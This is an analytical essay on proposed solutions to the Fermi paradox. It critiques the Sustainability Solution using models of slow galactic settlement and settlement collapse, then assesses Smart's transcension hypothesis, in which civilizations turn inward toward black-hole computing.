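Haqq-Misra and Baum say that Hart assumes exponential growth, but the passage they quote from him describes a front moving at a constant speed. At a constant speed, the settled volume grows only as the cube of time, and more slowly once the settled region is wider than the galaxy's disc is thick. After t years, the volume of a sphere expanding at constant speed grows by a fraction 3/t a year, which is 0.3 percent a year after a thousand years and 0.0003 percent after a million.

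Slower fronts need even less growth. If settlement spreads from one star to 100 billion in 300 million years, the number of settled stars doubles about 37 times, or once every 8 million years on average. Our species, by comparison, is only about 300,000 years old. Haqq-Misra and Baum do not make this calculation, but *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) contains a similar one for a period of 10 billion years, over which one doubling every 270 million years is enough.

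The number of settled worlds can rise while the population of each one stays constant, as Jason Wright and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. In their model, each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years, at about 30 kilometers a second, and technology never improves. The galaxy still fills within 100 million to a billion years. It's hard to see how growth this slow could be unsustainable. Sustainable living even speeds it up, because colonies that last longer send more ships.

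Haqq-Misra and Baum closely link expansion in space to growth in population and consumption, since shortages often drive people to migrate. Wright and colleagues doubt that shortages would drive migration between stars. They argue that ships could never carry away enough people to relieve crowding, and that small groups of Europeans first settled the Americas for social and political reasons.

Haqq-Misra's later work also weakens the link between growth in energy use and expansion into space. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) developed ten possible futures for human civilization over the next 1,000 years. In a sequel with the same main title, Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025) compared each future's energy use with the region of space from which it could draw resources. In the "Golden Age" future, people use only about a third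 more energy than today, but that region extends from Venus to Neptune.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra, who call the Sustainability Solution "a compelling possibility", describe a limit on energy use that should apply to every civilization, because all the energy it uses ends up as heat. If human energy use kept growing at 2.6 percent a year and none of it came from sunlight, this heat alone would warm the Earth by 12 degrees Celsius by about 2290. However, the limit applies to each planet separately, so a civilization could still settle other planets, and the heat would even give it a reason to do so.

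The energy that ships require is a better argument for slow expansion. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Ashworth's estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at a twentieth of the speed of light would need about 11,500 times as much energy as humanity now uses in a year. A civilization that stopped growing at our level could hardly supply that much. But the energy needed falls with the square of the speed. At 30 kilometers a second, the same ship would need about 5 percent of the energy we use in a year, though its passengers would spend more than 30,000 years covering each parsec. The length of the trip would not be a problem for robots. Slow growth can therefore explain Fact A only if every civilization either finds even slow ships impossible or decides not to send them, and such a decision is open to the objection of non-exclusiveness.

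### Settlements that die out

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, who include Wright, modeled what happens when stars move and settlements do not last. In their simulations, 10,000 star systems suitable for settlement drift through a box at about 30 kilometers a second. Each settled system sends a ship to the empty system within range that it can reach soonest. Many other systems may be unsuitable. The researchers call this the Aurora effect, after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson in which a habitable planet turns out to be impossible to settle.

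Moving stars carry their settlements with them. Even if ships are slow and seldom find a target in range, the front advances with the fastest stars, at around 100 kilometers a second, and crosses the galaxy in roughly 300 million years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues conclude that Newman and Sagan's fronts were so slow because the stars in their model did not move. This counts against the idea that slow-growing civilizations have not had time to get here.

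The results for short-lived settlements are more favorable to Haqq-Misra and Baum. A settlement "dies" in the model when it can no longer launch ships, whether because of extinction, exhausted resources or a permanent change of culture. Empty systems can later be settled again, and the galaxy reaches a balance in which

settled share = 1 − T / L.

Here L is how long a settlement lasts and T is how long it takes to launch a ship to another suitable system. If L is twice T, half of the suitable systems are occupied at any time, and if L is ten times T, 90 percent are. If L is less than T, all the settlements die out.

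This supports the idea of civilizations that expand and then collapse, without requiring a single disaster that empties the whole galaxy. But for less than a tenth of the suitable systems to be occupied, settlements must last at most 11 percent longer than they need to launch a ship. Clusters of nearby stars make such sparse settlement somewhat easier. In one simulation, settlements lasted 125,000 years and needed about 210,000 to launch a ship, so by the formula they should all have died out. Some survived in pockets of nearby stars that kept resettling one another, surrounded by large empty regions.

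The chance that the Earth would have been left alone in such a galaxy is much higher if settlements are clustered. In one of their examples, 3 percent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years. The chance that the Earth has gone unsettled for the past million years is then about 10 percent. But traces of a settlement on Earth may last about 4 million years, and by their formula the chance of going that long unsettled is about 1 in 10,000. In one simulation with clustered settlements, the chance for a million years was about 89 percent, which implies roughly 60 percent for 4 million if settlers arrive at random times.

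This explanation only has to hold on average, so a few longer-lived civilizations do not immediately refute it. They may eventually, because settlements that last longer or launch more often will found more colonies. If those colonies inherit the same traits, they will come to dominate the galaxy. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues left this variation out of their model, but they expect that in reality the fastest expanders would determine the rate of expansion. For the explanation to hold, collapse must therefore stop even the settlements best able to survive it. Wright and colleagues doubt that it would, because colonies separated by light years develop independently and one colony's ruin need not affect the rest.

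Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, later simulated collapse and recovery in the ten futures. Each civilization uses up a stock of resources until the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. The civilization then lies dormant, usually for decades, and starts again with part of the original stock. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in all 200 runs. Two never collapsed, but only because Blanco and colleagues had set both their resource use and their disaster risk to zero. They also chose the other values to fit the stories rather than estimating them from data.

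In the future with the least activity, the civilization flourishes for about 240 years and then alternates between roughly 24 active years and 100 dormant ones, so it is active for about 38 percent of the millennium. Blanco and colleagues suggest that many civilizations may be silent for long stretches, which could help explain why radio searches have found nothing. This does less to explain Fact A, because the simulated civilizations always recover, and one that is active for 24 years in every 124 could still launch a ship every 10,000 years. The model also leaves out travel between stars.

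### Advice for searchers and for humanity

If slow-growing and collapsed civilizations are the most likely to exist, searchers should look for the traces they leave. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that slow-growing civilizations might still send radio signals, and that automatic transmitters might keep broadcasting after their makers died. Astronomers could also look for oxygen, ozone and methane in the atmospheres of distant planets, but these gases are at best signs of life, not of technology.

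They prefer searching the solar system for probes like those Freitas described. Even a civilization that never colonizes the galaxy might explore it with small, long-lived probes, and finding one would be nearly conclusive evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence. The advice is sensible, but a civilization able to send a probe this far could probably also build Tipler's self-copying probes, and slow population growth would not limit their spread.

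Likavčan (2025), in *The Grass of the Universe*, brings the Sustainability Solution into the environmental humanities. He argues that technology is a temporary layer that will be reabsorbed into the biosphere. He considers sustainability too narrow a goal for life on Earth and prefers to ask how far a planet can support life and give rise to it. In his summary, the Sustainability Solution "rules out" civilizations that colonize solar systems or galaxies. This overstates the claim made by Haqq-Misra and Baum, who allow for slow colonization and for galactic empires that later fell.

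They also argue that the silence makes it more likely that humans need sustainable development to avoid collapse, because unsustainable growth might explain the silence. They give three reasons why the silence does not prove this. An asteroid might destroy civilization anyway, the limits to growth may lie beyond the Earth, and lasting exponential growth may be possible even if nobody has achieved it.

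How strongly the galaxy's silence suggests that fast growth always fails depends on how likely it is that other civilizations exist. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that fast growth always fails and a 50 percent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy. Suppose also that, if there are other civilizations, the chance of silence is 90 percent if fast growth always fails and 30 percent if it can last. The silence then raises the probability that fast growth always fails from 50 to 59 percent. For someone who is already 90 percent sure that humans are alone, it rises only to 52 percent.

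## The extrapolation from miniaturization to civilizations that turn inward

Haqq-Misra and Baum think civilizations run into limits when they grow outward. In *The transcension hypothesis* (*Acta Astronautica*, 2012), the futurist John Smart argues that advanced civilizations grow inward instead. In his view, they move to ever smaller, denser and more efficient scales until they end up in something like a black hole and in effect leave the visible universe.

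Smart had published a first version in 2002. Giulio Prisco's *Practical Cosmology* (2002), a mailing-list post from that June, summarizes the idea that a civilization that learns to contact others or to expand soon also learns to leave space-time for a more attractive environment, and does so. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, traces similar ideas to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who suggested in 1933 that older civilizations had evolved into a kind of "superreason". More recently, *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) explains the silence by an "unconstrained transcension".

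### Why Smart writes "invariably"

Smart takes his terms from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how embryos grow and how that growth evolved. He calls the unpredictable, varied part of a process "evolution" and the predictable part "development". Identical twins, for example, have different fingerprints, but both grow two eyes and reach puberty at about the same age. Smart thinks the universe has both parts. Stars of the same type, for instance, develop through the same stages. On this view, civilizations may have very different languages and histories, but all of them turn inward, much as all healthy children reach puberty.

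Hart had raised the objection of non-exclusiveness against the idea that other civilizations turn to contemplation. A law of development would directly meet that objection, which is why Smart says that advanced civilizations "invariably" leave. Any that stayed in ordinary space would be "developmental failures", which he says are very rare late in the life of a developing organism.

### From smaller devices to black holes

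Smart observes that devices do more and more with less space, time, energy and matter (STEM), a trend he calls STEM compression. He cites the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's figures for the power flowing through each kilogram of a system. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a human body uses about 2, a brain about 15 and computer chips far more.

Intelligence then becomes postbiological, running on machines instead of in living brains. Signals travel over a million times faster in electronic circuits than in nerves, and packing the parts closer together shortens the distance signals have to travel. This trend would have to end when matter became dense enough to collapse into a black hole. Clément Vidal (2011), in *Black Holes*, cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that computers would reach this limit by 2205 if their power kept doubling every 18 months, in line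 with Moore's law. That would take about 135 doublings from the laptops of 2000.

Smart suggests that a black hole could serve an advanced mind as an ideal computer and a source of energy, since gas falling toward a spinning black hole can release about 50 times as much energy as nuclear fusion. It might also create new universes. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that every black hole produces a universe with slightly different constants, and Smart thinks intelligent life could play a part in this process.

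A less obvious attraction of black holes is that time passes more slowly near them than far away. A mind there would see the rest of the universe speed up, and could watch millions of years of history in what felt like a few years. For that mind, the wait for other civilizations' black holes to merge with its own would also feel short. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021), Smart suggests that the civilizations would then compare their science and experiences, which are incomplete in different ways.

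### Whether the trend amounts to a law

Chaisson's figures do not clearly support extrapolating to black holes. A black hole swallowing gas at the highest steady rate releases only about 6 watts per kilogram of its mass, which is less than a brain releases. An isolated black hole as heavy as the Sun releases almost nothing. The list also consists of the most concentrated thing at each stage, and these are different kinds of things, such as stars and brains, rather than phases in the development of a single thing.

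Human technology has spread outward while its parts have shrunk. Vidal says that our civilization has become steadily more efficient while using more energy in total. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) reports that SpaceX plans up to a million satellites as orbital data centers for AI, with about 120 kilowatts of computing on each of the first models. Ivliev treats this plan as an ambition, not a forecast. If it succeeds, chips with parts a few nanometers wide will have led people to build heavy industry in space.

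Vidal also thinks that intelligence moves toward smaller scales and eventually toward black holes. He uses the cosmologist John Barrow's ranking of civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from objects a meter across down to the structure of space-time at 10⁻³⁵ meters. Humans can manipulate individual atoms. Vidal argues that there is more to explore below the human scale than above it, and the range below a meter does span more powers of ten, about 35 compared with 27 above. But most matter and energy lies far from any one civilization's home, and exploring smaller scales has so far required larger machines. The Large Hadron Collider, which probes distances of about 10⁻¹⁹ meters, is 27 kilometers around.

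The biological analogy is weaker still as evidence. Biologists have watched a great many embryos develop predictably, but nobody has watched a civilization turn inward. Embryos develop predictably because their genes come from a long line of ancestors that developed successfully. The universe has no known ancestors, so Smart needs something like Smolin's theory, for which there is no direct evidence. Even if Smolin is right, natural selection among universes would hardly favor intelligence unless minds did something more than add black holes, such as choosing the new universe's constants. The Milky Way already contains around 100 million black holes left by dead stars, so if 10,000 civilizations each added one, the total would rise by only 0.01 percent.

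Also, an embryo that fails to develop usually dies, but a civilization that failed to turn inward would survive and have the whole galaxy to itself. Ćirković, discussing an earlier version of Smart's idea, thought the change described by such hypotheses was too vague to say with confidence whether they resolve the Fermi paradox. Smart maintains in the 2012 paper that people may be able to measure the process today, even without a good physical theory of it.

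### Computing in or near a black hole

Known physics allows black holes to process information, but a civilization would have less reason to want one than Smart supposes. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated that a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, whether it fills a liter or is compressed into a black hole. Compression cuts its memory from about 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶, but lets signals cross it much faster. This helps with problems that have to be worked through one step at a time, and does little for problems that many processors can share.

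Getting the answer out of a black hole is harder. The only known way is through Hawking radiation, which black holes emit as they evaporate. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, say that reading results from this radiation could be difficult, and that a black hole must be quite small to compute anything useful in a human lifetime. By the standard formula, a one-kilogram black hole evaporates in less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, while one with the mass of the Earth takes more than 10⁵⁰ years. A black hole of about 100,000 tonnes would last about a year, but it would emit over a thousand times as much power as humanity uses.

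Such computers might be easy to notice. Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, also expect every sufficiently advanced civilization to compute with black holes. But they think these civilizations would make large numbers of microscopic ones, because of a trade-off between storing information efficiently and retrieving it quickly. They calculate that IceCube, a neutrino detector in Antarctica, could pick up the radiation from these black holes if at least about 2,500 civilizations each commanded the power of a star.

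A civilization could avoid these problems by staying just outside a large black hole, but slowing time this way has drawbacks. For one year to pass there while a million pass elsewhere, the civilization would have to hover about 6 centimeters above the edge of a hole of ten solar masses, against a pull more than 10¹⁷ times the Earth's gravity. Orbiting a very rapidly spinning hole would avoid this weight. Either way, the civilization's computers would run a million times slower as seen from outside. A machine mind could also skip a million years without a black hole, by switching itself off for that time.

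### Predictions for searchers

Smart expects young civilizations to leak radar, radio and television signals for a while, then stop, "without exception", as they turn inward. A civilization that kept broadcasting for many thousands of years after becoming postbiological would therefore be evidence against his hypothesis, as would an old civilization spread over many stars. He does allow for brief broadcasts and small engineering projects by immature civilizations.

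He also predicts that astronomers will find signs of life on far fewer planets in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable region than farther out, because the older civilizations should lie in that ring and most of them should have turned inward already.

Both tests would be hard to carry out. If a new civilization arises every ten years, as Newman and Sagan assumed, and each leaks signals for 200 years, about 20 are leaking at any time. The nearest would typically be about 10,000 light years away, too far for present telescopes to pick up ordinary leakage. Signals may also stop for more mundane reasons. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, points out that Earth's radio leakage peaked in the mid-twentieth century and has declined since, as transmission became more efficient. A shortage of living planets in the inner ring might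 only mean that supernovae are more common there.

Smart argues that civilizations are so far apart, and turn inward so soon, that two-way conversation is hardly possible, which leaves one-way messages and probes. These would make the civilizations that received them more alike, so they would have less to teach one another when they finally met. He suggests that all advanced civilizations might therefore forbid such messages on ethical grounds, which is a version of the zoo hypothesis. Some civilizations could break this rule, so this part of his argument is again open to Hart's objection.

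### Why some civilizations would still expand

Minds that had turned inward could still use matter and energy from outside. In Lloyd's calculation, a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its mass, so a civilization that had reached the limit could compute faster only by adding mass, and the Sun has 333,000 times as much as the Earth. Reilly and Lloyd add that every operation uses some energy capable of doing work, and that correcting errors takes a steady supply of it.

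Vidal therefore expects advanced civilizations to feed on stars. He suggests that some X-ray binaries, in which a black hole or other dense object pulls gas from a companion star, may be civilizations, though he accepts that all of them may be natural. Ćirković and Robert Bradbury had argued that civilizations would move toward the cold outer edge of the galaxy to compute efficiently, because processing information takes less energy at low temperatures. A large black hole is even colder than empty space and would be an excellent place to dump waste heat, which gives some support to Smart's view.

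Vinn doubts that advanced minds need a technological civilization at all. He argues that technology makes up for human limits, as writing does for poor memory, and that an immortal mind with boundless memory and senses would have no use for it. He presumes that all successful civilizations eventually produce something close to such a mind and then abandon their technology. Smart's civilizations, by contrast, depend on the most advanced technology possible. Vinn's argument holds for an unlimited mind, but Lloyd's limits rule one out. A limited mind, however powerful, could still gain from more matter and energy.

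Ivliev argues that a civilization could turn inward and still send out probes, and that probes require few resources. Accelerating ten kilograms to a hundredth of the speed of light takes 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much energy as falls on a square kilometer of solar collectors near the Earth in nine hours. Smart thinks a probe may not be worth even those few resources if every civilization ends up in the same kind of place.

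But in Prisco's summary of the theory, civilizations gain the ability to expand shortly before they can turn inward. Suppose that 10,000 civilizations each spend 200 years at that stage. Each one's chance of launching a self-copying probe in any year would have to be below about 1 in 3 million to give even odds that none launched one during that time. A single probe would restore Hart's problem, because its copies would keep spreading after its makers had turned inward.
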